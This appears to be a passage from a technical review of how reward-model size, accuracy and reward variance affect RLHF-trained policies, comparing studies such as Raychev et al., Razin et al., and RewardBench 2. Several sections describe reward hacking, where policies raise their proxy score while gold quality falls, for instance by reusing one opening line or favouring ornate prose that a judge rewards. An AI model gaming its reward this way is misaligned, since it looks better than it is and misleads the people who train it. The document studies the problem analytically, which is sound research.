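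The policies probably also moved different distances from their starting points. NVIDIA trained for hundreds of steps without a KL penalty, while PPO in the 2024 study had one. Under the RL law of Gao and colleagues, the difference in gold reward between two reward models with the same α grows with distance. In the earlier invented example, the smaller and larger reward models give gold rewards of 0.92 and 0.95 at a KL distance of 4 nats, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect. At 55 nats they give 1.48 and 1.77, so a study that kept its policy near the start would find only about a tenth of the difference found in a longer run. Neither study reports the distances needed to check this.

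The labels may matter too. If GPT-4 favored longer answers when it rated UltraFeedback, a larger reward model would have learned that preference more faithfully. NVIDIA's data included pairs in which the more polished answer was deliberately wrong. A large reward model might benefit more from such pairs because it can learn what the better answer has in common with the prompt. This is a guess, since neither team trained both sizes on both kinds of data.

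The measure and the distance seem the more likely reasons. Together they suggest that a larger reward model helps most in long runs, on qualities where a small one can reward style instead of substance. It may help very little in a short, tightly constrained run.

### How quickly the benefit shrinks

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* gives the most complete set of published scores for a fixed policy and a range of larger reward models. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and learns when to use tools. The reward models are the same four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct that NVIDIA started from. The table shows how many points the trained policy gained over the untrained one on three tests of finding small details in high-resolution images.

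| Reward model | V\* | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 14B | 16.8 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 32B | 18.9 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| 72B | 21.0 | 7.3 | 11.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter reward model produced about half the gain of the 72-billion one. Doubling its size raised that share to at least three quarters, and the 32-billion model reached about nine tenths. The gain kept growing up to ten times the policy's size, but the first doubling added about as much as the next fivefold increase, or more. The study attributes the difference to noisier scores from the smaller reward models, which made it harder for the policy to tell similar reasoning apart. The study used questions with correct answers, so the pattern may not carry over to chat.

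*rePIRL* (2026) tested a reward model smaller than the policy, again on a task with correct answers. Its reward model scores the individual steps of a mathematical solution. A 3-billion-parameter policy did worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model than with a 3-billion one, but still better than with a standard method that had no such reward model.

None of these experiments can separate the effect of the size ratio from that of absolute size, but NVIDIA's final models provide weak evidence about the ratio. The same 72-billion-parameter reward model raised the ArenaHard score of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy by 18.2 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter one by 19.2, so the gain didn't shrink when the ratio fell from 9 to 5. These two policies are too close in size to settle the question, which is why Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both models in one study.

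## What happens when one study varies both sizes?

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published experiments that varied both policy size and reward model size within one setup. Larger reward models trained better policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. Larger policies also finished with higher ratings, but with one of the two kinds of reward model they began to overoptimize much sooner. A single gold model produced all these ratings, and the team didn't check the effects of size against any other judge or against people.

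### Two kinds of judge

The reward models, called judges, are language models that read two stories written for the same prompt and pick the better one. An Answer-Only judge writes only its verdict, while a Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. The team trained both kinds from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The labels came from the gold model, an Answer-Only judge with 32 billion parameters. It had learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes, and its predictions matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used it to label about 21,800 pairs for training the smaller judges. Answer-Only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct verdict, while Thinking judges learned by GRPO, which rewarded any reasoning that ended in the correct verdict. A difference between the two kinds could therefore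 come from the reasoning or from the training method.

The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO. Online DPO brings back what ordinary DPO leaves out, a separate reward model and fresh responses from the policy. At each step the current policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders, and the trainer drops the pair if the two verdicts conflict. For every remaining pair, with y₁ as the preferred story, the policy minimizes the usual DPO loss:

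−log σ(λΔ), where Δ = log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))

Δ is zero at the start and grows as the policy shifts probability from the rejected story to the preferred one. The term 1 − σ(λΔ) scales each pair's contribution to the gradient. It starts at 0.5 and, when Δ reaches 20, has fallen to 0.40 with λ = 0.02, the value in most runs, but to 0.12 with λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point.

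To track quality, the team saved the policy's stories every 10 steps and had the gold model compare stories from different snapshots. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A snapshot that leads another by D points should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of snapshots. The main pool comes from 16 runs of about 460 steps each, covering eight pairings of policy and judge size with both kinds of judge. A run's "top-five Elo" is the average rating of its five best snapshots, so one lucky snapshot affects it less than it affects the peak.

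### Judges larger than the policy

The table shows top-five Elo for a 4-billion-parameter policy. (The figure for the 4-billion Thinking judge follows from its published distance to the Answer-Only one.)

| Judge | Size ratio | Answer-Only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1 | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 8B | 2 | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 3.5 | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With Answer-Only judges, the gains continued well above a size ratio of one. The gold model should choose stories from the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge over those from the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge about 72% of the time. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, each doubling of judge size added about 90 points on average. A line through the whole range from 0.6 to 14 billion gives 136 points per doubling, so doubling probably helped more when the judge was smaller.

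Thinking judges improved less regularly. Increasing their size from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 162 points, but increasing it again to 14 billion lost 51. Each pairing was run only once, so a loss of that size may be due to chance.

These results show that a larger judge trained a better policy in about 460 steps. The capacity hypothesis is the stronger claim that a larger reward model raises the level at which gains stop. The Answer-Only runs can't test this. The three in the table peaked at steps 420, 460 and 430, so the policies may still have been improving when the recorded window ended. A larger judge could also have made them learn faster without changing the level at which they would stop improving.

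The optimizer's settings also limited these policies. In separate runs, Raychev and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.002, and the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. The rating did not rise with every reduction, but the loosest setting gave the best result. Most of the size comparisons used λ = 0.02, so a looser setting might have improved those policies with the same judges.

In *EvoLM* (2026), larger judges did not always produce better policies. The study used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, without further training, as judges to reward an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, while those trained with larger judges averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, which did very badly on a standard test of reward models, produced a policy that averaged 67.9%.

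However, the 8-billion-parameter model also wrote a rubric for each prompt, and these judges only had to apply it, so a larger model did much of the work of judging. Most of the 12 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or programming, where preference training tends to change scores less than it changes the quality of open-ended writing. The result suggests that a small judge can be enough when something else supplies the criteria, but it is weak evidence about how well a small judge would do if it had to find its own reasons for preferring one story to another.

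### When larger policies peak sooner

The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked higher than the other three policies with either kind of 4-billion-parameter judge. With the Answer-Only judge, it had the highest top-five Elo of all 16 runs, at 1,645, but with the Thinking judge it peaked early and then declined.

The 4-billion policy had such a decline between steps 320 and 460. Its rating under its own Thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, which is overoptimization by definition. (These ratings come from smaller pools, so they don't match the table above.) The drop in gold rating implies that the gold model would prefer the policy's step-320 stories to its step-460 stories about 85% of the time.

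Setting the peaks beside the size ratios reveals a pattern in the Thinking runs.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | Peak with Thinking judge | Peak with Answer-Only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | 0.5 | about step 130 | step 450 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | about step 320 | step 420 |
| 4B | 8B | 2 | step 460 | step 460 |
| 4B | 14B | 3.5 | step 440 | step 430 |

With Thinking judges, the peak came later as the ratio of judge size to policy size rose from 0.5 to 2, whether the policy was smaller or the judge was larger. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy with the 4-billion judge, a ratio of 2.4, also peaked near the end of the window. Enlarging the judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters delayed the peak by at least 140 steps, the study's best evidence that a larger reward model postpones overoptimization.

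The ratio account predicts this order, but so does any account in which a larger policy makes the peak come earlier and a larger judge makes it come later. Pairing an 8-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter Thinking judge would help to distinguish these accounts. If only the ratio mattered, that policy would peak near step 320, like the 4-billion policy with the 4-billion judge. The team didn't run this pairing, and every pairing it did run included at least one 4-billion model.

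The positions of the peaks are also uncertain, because the ratings fluctuate. In one run with an untrained Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. The ratings are too noisy to distinguish a peak at step 440 from one at step 460, but peaks at steps 130 and 320 probably do differ.

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL distance as a smaller one. The Thinking runs could agree with this if the 8-billion policy covered in 130 steps the KL distance that took the 4-billion policy 320. If the square root of KL grows in proportion to steps, as it roughly did in 2022, the larger policy would have to move about 2.5 times as fast. But in 2022 the larger policy moved more slowly than the smaller one. So the Thinking runs probably conflict with the 2022 finding, while the Answer-Only runs, where policy size hardly affected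 the peak, are compatible with it.

Some independent evidence suggests that stronger policies are harder for reasoning judges to assess. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions, reasoning in writing before each verdict. As the solver became stronger, the checkers caught a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. By this account, a larger policy would make more convincing mistakes, which a Thinking judge would be more likely to reward. But the study tested fixed solutions and trained no policies, and this account doesn't explain why an Answer-Only judge of the same size lasted for over 400 steps.

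### Why the more accurate judge trained the worse policy

At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold model's labels more often than the Answer-Only judges did on a fixed set of 1,000 pairs of human-written stories. Yet the policies trained with Answer-Only judges scored higher in seven of the eight pairings, and their average lead across all eight was 107 points of top-five Elo. The exception was the smallest policy, which scored 19 points higher when trained with a Thinking judge.

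The same thing happened when Raychev and colleagues trained policies with versions of the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge taken from different stages of its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. The versions were the same kind of judge and the same size, so neither the written reasoning nor the number of parameters can explain the difference.

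The DPO loss shows how this is possible. When the judge orders a pair correctly, the loss is −log σ(λΔ). When it gets the order wrong, the trainer minimizes −log σ(−λΔ) instead. The difference between the two gradients is

∇[−log σ(−λΔ)] − ∇[−log σ(λΔ)] = λ∇Δ

Suppose one reward model misjudges about 20% of response pairs, sometimes favoring ornate prose and sometimes plain prose. Another misjudges only about 15%, but always in favor of ornate prose. The first model's errors mostly cancel out over many prompts, while the second's keep pushing the policy toward ornate prose. As the policy writes more of it, the second model's error rate may rise well above 15%. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs would not reveal the consistent bias or the rising error rate.

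The rule for dropping pairs can add to the difference. It drops pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order of the stories, so the policy learns from a different set of stories under each judge. Raychev and colleagues offer the mathematics as a possible explanation but didn't measure these effects in their runs.

They also suggest a reason that applies only to Thinking judges. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so a judge could learn unsound reasoning that still reaches the right answer on human-written stories. That reasoning might fail once the policy's stories differ from human-written ones. With Thinking judges, the policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and their last snapshot, compared with 60 with Answer-Only judges. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

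Earlier work suggested the opposite. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), which shares two authors with the 2026 study, trained judges on reasoning they had generated themselves. These judges beat conventional reward models by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar kinds of comparison. However, unfamiliar text from a fixed test set is easier to judge than text from a policy that has learned which stories its judge prefers. A judge can do well on the test set and still have weaknesses that only training a policy against it would expose.

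### Does another judge agree?

The gold model may favor some judges for reasons unrelated to story quality. It is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the Answer-Only judges resemble it in family, format and training method. The 14-billion-parameter judge is also the closest to it in size. This resemblance could inflate both the apparent advantage of Answer-Only judges and the apparent benefit of making them larger. The 2022 experiment had the same weakness, because its proxies and gold model shared an architecture.

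More specifically, Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges might revert to the preferences of the models they started from when they score stories unlike their training data. If the gold model and the Answer-Only judges revert to similar preferences, they will keep agreeing with each other regardless of what readers would think. They propose comparing the gold model with the 32-billion-parameter model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, but didn't run this test.

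The stories give a reason for doubt. In the run where the policy and the Answer-Only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader might like one such story but would surely notice the repetition after seeing twenty. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for writing the same opening for every prompt.

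The team also had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It judged 40 pairs from policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges and 40 from policies trained with 14-billion-parameter judges. Each story came from the point where its policy's gold rating peaked.

| Judge used in training | Answer-Only win rate implied by gold ratings | Win rate under Qwen3-235B | 95% interval |
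|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 42.5% (17 of 40) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 14B | 82% | 62.5% (25 of 40) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive because Answer-Only won only 42 of the 80 comparisons. The check does leave open which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold model's ratings exaggerate the Answer-Only advantage, because the win rates they imply lie above both intervals. Part of the shortfall could come from noise, since random choices by a judge pull every win rate toward 50%. Qwen3-235B also followed a different set of instructions and saw each pair in only one order.

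This check compared kinds of judge, not their sizes. A test of whether size matters outside the gold model's ratings would have to compare stories from the policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter judges, preferably using human readers.

### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

A developer with a total of 12 billion parameters to allocate could pair an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge, or a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge. With Answer-Only judges, the pair with the larger policy had the higher top-five Elo, 1,645 against 1,513. With Thinking judges, the pair with the larger judge scored higher, 1,488 against 1,402, possibly in part because the 8-billion policy peaked early under the small Thinking judge.

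Raychev and colleagues also fitted top-five Elo in all 16 runs with a formula that is linear in the logarithms of the two sizes. For each kind of judge, with P for the policy's size and J for the judge's, it has the form

Elo = c + b_P · log₂ P + b_J · log₂ J

| Kind of judge | Points per doubling of the policy (b_P) | Points per doubling of the judge (b_J) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-Only | 176 | 136 |
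| Thinking | 119 | 116 |

For a fixed total P + J, the formula gives the highest rating when the policy's share of the parameters is b_P / (b_P + b_J). That share is 56% with Answer-Only judges and 51% with Thinking judges, both close to an even split. If the total were 12 billion parameters, the policy would get 6.8 billion and 6.1 billion, respectively.

However, the formula is too rough to settle the choice. It predicts that the 8-billion policy beats the reverse pairing by 40 points with Answer-Only judges and by 3 with Thinking judges. The 8-billion policy actually won by 132 points with Answer-Only judges but lost by 86 with Thinking judges, so the formula is off by about 90 points each time. It explains 95% of the variation in top-five Elo, but it has six adjustable numbers for 16 runs, and much of that variation is the large, unsurprising difference between the smallest and largest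 models.

The policy's coefficient also includes the advantage that larger policies have before RLHF, because top-five Elo measures the policy's final quality rather than its improvement. The 176 points per doubling are therefore compatible with the smaller gains for larger policies in the 2022 and 2024 studies. The final rating is what matters to a developer who wants the best final policy, but the improvement during RLHF would be more informative about what limits training.

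Older work on best-of-n reached opposite conclusions about the same choice. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a "generator" to solve school mathematics problems and a "verifier" to estimate whether a solution was correct. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the verifier picked one. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics, which wouldn't need many parameters. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then got worse, apparently because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

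*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) tested all nine combinations of three sizes on the same benchmark, with 48 solutions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Generator | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

Here the small generator with the large verifier scored higher, 76.1% to 71.7%. It also scored higher on a second benchmark, but by a smaller margin, 74.1% to 72.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that parameters may be more useful in the verifier.

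The disagreement probably comes from how the generators were trained. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on about 7,500 problems, and a 6-billion-parameter generator solved about a fifth of the test problems in one attempt. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 12.3 million synthetic problems. Their smallest generator solved 63.1% without a verifier, and one ten times larger solved 68.2%. Enlarging a generator helps little once the small one can do most of the task, so extra parameters help more in the verifier. A weak generator may write no correct solution, in which case even a perfect verifier cannot find one.

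Zhou and colleagues also found that a strong verifier can partly make up for a smaller generator. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the performance gap between Gemma2 generators with 9 and 27 billion parameters shrank by about 76%. But with strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter verifier sometimes did as well as GPT-4o because neither helped much.

Results from best-of-n may not carry over to RLHF. After RLHF, the policy answers without the reward model, which is a reason to put more of the parameters into the policy. Verifier errors also affect the two methods differently. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures the effect of a verifier in training and in best-of-n separately, for a policy of about 1 billion parameters. In best-of-32, a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Reversing a random 10% of its verdicts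 cut accuracy to 53.1%, which removed over two fifths of the gain. Training can partly average out such random errors, but best-of-n depends on the verifier's verdicts on each problem separately.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute. By the usual rule of thumb, a model uses about 2 operations per parameter to process or generate a token and about 6 to train on it. For each pair in online DPO, the policy generates and trains on both stories, and a frozen copy of the starting policy processes both. This takes about 20 operations per policy parameter for each token of one story's length. An Answer-Only judge processes both stories in both orders, which takes about 8 per judge parameter.

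| Policy | Answer-Only judge | Relative training cost | Top-five Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8B | 144 | 1,513 |
| 8B | 4B | 192 | 1,645 |
| 4B | 14B | 192 | 1,630 |

On this estimate, the two ways of splitting 12 billion parameters did not cost the same, because the run with the larger policy needed a third more computation. For the same money, a developer could have kept the 4-billion policy and used a 14-billion judge, with almost the same result. (The estimate ignores prompts, discarded pairs and the cost of training the judge. Thinking judges cost more because they also write out their reasoning.)

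Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics while holding computation roughly fixed. The rewards came either from simple rules or from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores each step of a solution. With rules, the training reward was highest when about 72% of the computation went to updating the policy. With the reward model that share fell to about 44%, partly because scoring the solutions used some of the computation. The best policy trained with the reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test questions, three more than the best policy trained with a simple check of the final answer, which solved 70.8%. On this task, a program can supply the reward with very little computation.

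## Does a more accurate reward model always train a better policy?

A reward model that ranks responses more accurately can train a worse policy, as happened with the story judges of Raychev and colleagues. The capacity hypothesis assumes that more parameters make a reward model more accurate and that accuracy makes the trained policy better, but the second link is unreliable. Policy quality also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy itself writes and on how well the two models fit together, and parameter count determines neither of these.

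### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three small policies, T5-small, T5-base and T5-large (about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters), to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored an answer's relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models were all the same size because they all started from Longformer-base, a model for reading long texts. Chen and colleagues varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points.

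| Quality scored | Training steps | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of the final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues ran PPO against these reward models and graded the resulting policies with three independent reward models. The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model for all three qualities and at all three policy sizes. They suspect that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models.

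This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of, say, 20 reward models would have only a 5% chance of training the best policy, so we would expect luck alone to produce a winner from the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues also used one random seed and show the policies' results only as plotted surfaces, so it is hard to tell how much worse the policies trained with the most accurate reward models were than the best policy.

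The evaluators are hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, which is another possible weakness. However, an evaluator that resembles the most accurate reward model should favor the policy trained against that model, and the evaluators didn't. This suggests that the policy had trouble learning from the model's scores, even though they ranked responses comparatively well.

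The setting is also far from current practice. The policies were small, the dataset had 3,853 training questions, and training stopped whenever the KL distance passed a threshold. Chen and colleagues say they didn't explore different reward model sizes, so their result is about how long to train a reward model of one size. It can't show whether a larger, more accurate one would have had the same problem.

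### Why accurate scores can produce slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. If a policy's responses all get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the scores rank the responses correctly.

They measure this with reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

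Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²], with y drawn from π

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes independently. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends only on the gaps between them.

Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

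V^(−1/3)

A thousandfold reduction in V therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, and the actual time may grow by more. The bound holds for both gold and proxy reward. The proof shows that when V is small, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

The team also proves that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes gold reward rise arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it rise quickly. The proof covers only simplified tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and assumes exact gradients.

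For example, a policy might answer a question with a careful explanation, a fluent explanation that contains a subtle error, or an off-topic reply.

| Response | Gold reward | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Subtly flawed | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Off-topic | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The accurate reward model orders all three pairs correctly. The rough one gets two of the three right, because it prefers the off-topic reply to the flawed explanation. For a tabular policy without a KL penalty, the average gold reward ḡ initially rises at the rate

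Σ π(y)² · (g(y) − ḡ) · (r(y) − r̄)

where g is the gold reward and the sum runs over the three responses. Suppose a weak policy writes the careful, flawed and off-topic responses 10%, 40% and 50% of the time, while a strong policy writes the first two equally often and never goes off topic.

| Policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Initial rate of gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Accurate | 0.161 | 0.038 |
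| Weak | Rough | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| Strong | Accurate | 0.000025 | 0.00075 |
| Strong | Rough | 0.090 | 0.045 |

The weak policy initially learns about 20 times as fast from the accurate reward model as from the rough one, mainly by avoiding off-topic replies. The strong policy learns 60 times as fast from the rough model as from the accurate one. The rough model misscores off-topic replies, but this doesn't affect the strong policy because it never writes them.

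Slow learning becomes a lasting limit when the objective includes a KL penalty. By the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, a gap of 0.01 with a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the careful response by only 1.1. The strong policy would end up writing it 52% of the time under the accurate reward model and 99.8% under the rough one. In terms of gold reward, the accurate reward model would eventually add 0.27 to the weak policy's average but only 0.015 to the strong policy's. (Even for the weak policy, the rough reward model has the better optimum under this penalty, although learning from it is slower at first. Speed and final quality can point in different directions.)

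Multiplying all the scores by a constant would increase their variance, but Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the scores this way didn't change the trends. GRPO's rescaling would restore full-sized updates, but it would magnify a 0.01 bonus for an extra sentence as much as any other difference in score.

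### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against several reward models. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold model. They trained five proxies from the same fine-tuned policy, so each proxy was the same size as the policy. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. The team made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order.

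| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly with the sixth reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training against a proxy raised gold reward faster than training against the gold model.

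After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one that the team designed to be accurate but unhelpful. As Razin and colleagues note, accuracy therefore won't usually have a negative correlation with the increase in gold reward.

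Accuracy on a test set can also be misleading. In the table, the proxy trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models with this pattern tended to cause overoptimization.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When policies were trained on the proxy reward models, gold reward leveled off earlier than when they were trained on the gold model, and with enough training it could fall. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. The experiment casts more doubt on accuracy as a predictor of early progress than as a predictor of peak gold reward, and the capacity hypothesis is about the peak.

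A further experiment used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Tulu-V2 | 8B | 74.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 90.9 |
| RM-Gemma | 2B | 65.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2 | 2B | 88.4 |

The reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward because its scores were too inaccurate. A reward model therefore needs both accuracy and enough reward variance, and whether its variance is high enough depends on the policy.

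The size of the reward model relative to the policy may therefore matter. If larger policies write responses of more uniform quality, a given reward model may score those responses closer together, and larger policies would then learn more slowly. Razin and colleagues didn't test this across a range of policy sizes. A larger reward model would help only if it widened the gaps between the scores of the policy's responses.

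### How good does the starting policy have to be?

A policy can also be too weak for RLHF to work. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on simple stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, for 15 runs in total. They built each reward model from the fine-tuned policy it would later train, so the two were again the same size.

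They measured a policy's initial fluency by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words) the model is choosing among. Lower is better. The average reward rose by more than 0.2 in five runs, and all five started with a perplexity below 20. None of the seven runs that started above 20 gained more than 0.05.

But fluency wasn't sufficient. Three of the eight runs with perplexity below 20 gained nothing, and all three were on news articles. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO needs both a fluent starting policy and a reward model that can tell the policy's responses apart, whatever the parameter count. The largest policy, for example, gained 1.36 on simple stories, where its perplexity was 6.5, but lost 1.04 on Wikipedia text, where its perplexity was 25.4.

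These numbers are proxy rewards, because the same reward model trained the policy and scored it. The runs without gains therefore did not raise even the score they were trained on. Overoptimization can't explain that, and the theory of Razin and colleagues fits it better. The comparisons may be part of the reason. Haque and colleagues made them by cutting texts short, shuffling sentences or swapping in a passage from another example. If a fluent policy rarely makes such mistakes, its responses may all get similar scores.

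The threshold of 20 is only a rough guide. Different reward models use different scales, so a gain of 0.2 can mean different things in different runs. The five policies that improved had estimated win rates of 52.8% to 59.9% over the starting policy, and only three of these gains were statistically significant. Training lasted just 250 steps, and some of the other policies might have improved later.

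### Reward models with a different base

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores predict results. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 performance well, with a correlation of 0.87.

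PPO was a different matter. The team used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks at the start. The reward models also had 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results in each group, using the best checkpoint from each PPO run. (The best-of-16 averages come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared with the PPO averages.)

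| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 3 deliberately bad ones from the Tulu family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

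Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores spanned 19 points and PPO results only 1.2. The least accurate trained a slightly better policy than the most accurate, 60.2 against 59.8. The deliberately bad reward models did worse, so a benchmark can identify reward models to avoid. Above a fairly modest score, though, the benchmark barely predicted which reward model would train the best policy.

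The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16, but one of them raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points. This happened even though their base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy, Tulu 3, come from the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training. Reducing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap.

In best-of-16 sampling, the Llama-based reward models were better than the others at choosing among responses from the same policy that PPO started from. Poor fit, in the usual sense that the reward model misjudges the policy's responses, therefore doesn't explain this well. The problem must begin during PPO training, either because PPO couldn't learn well from the scores or because the reward models misjudged the policy's responses as it changed. Low reward variance could cause the first problem, but Malik and colleagues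 didn't report reward variance for these runs.

They did find that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. They had reward models score responses by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models from the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy toward Llama's style without improving its answers. The preference is small, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

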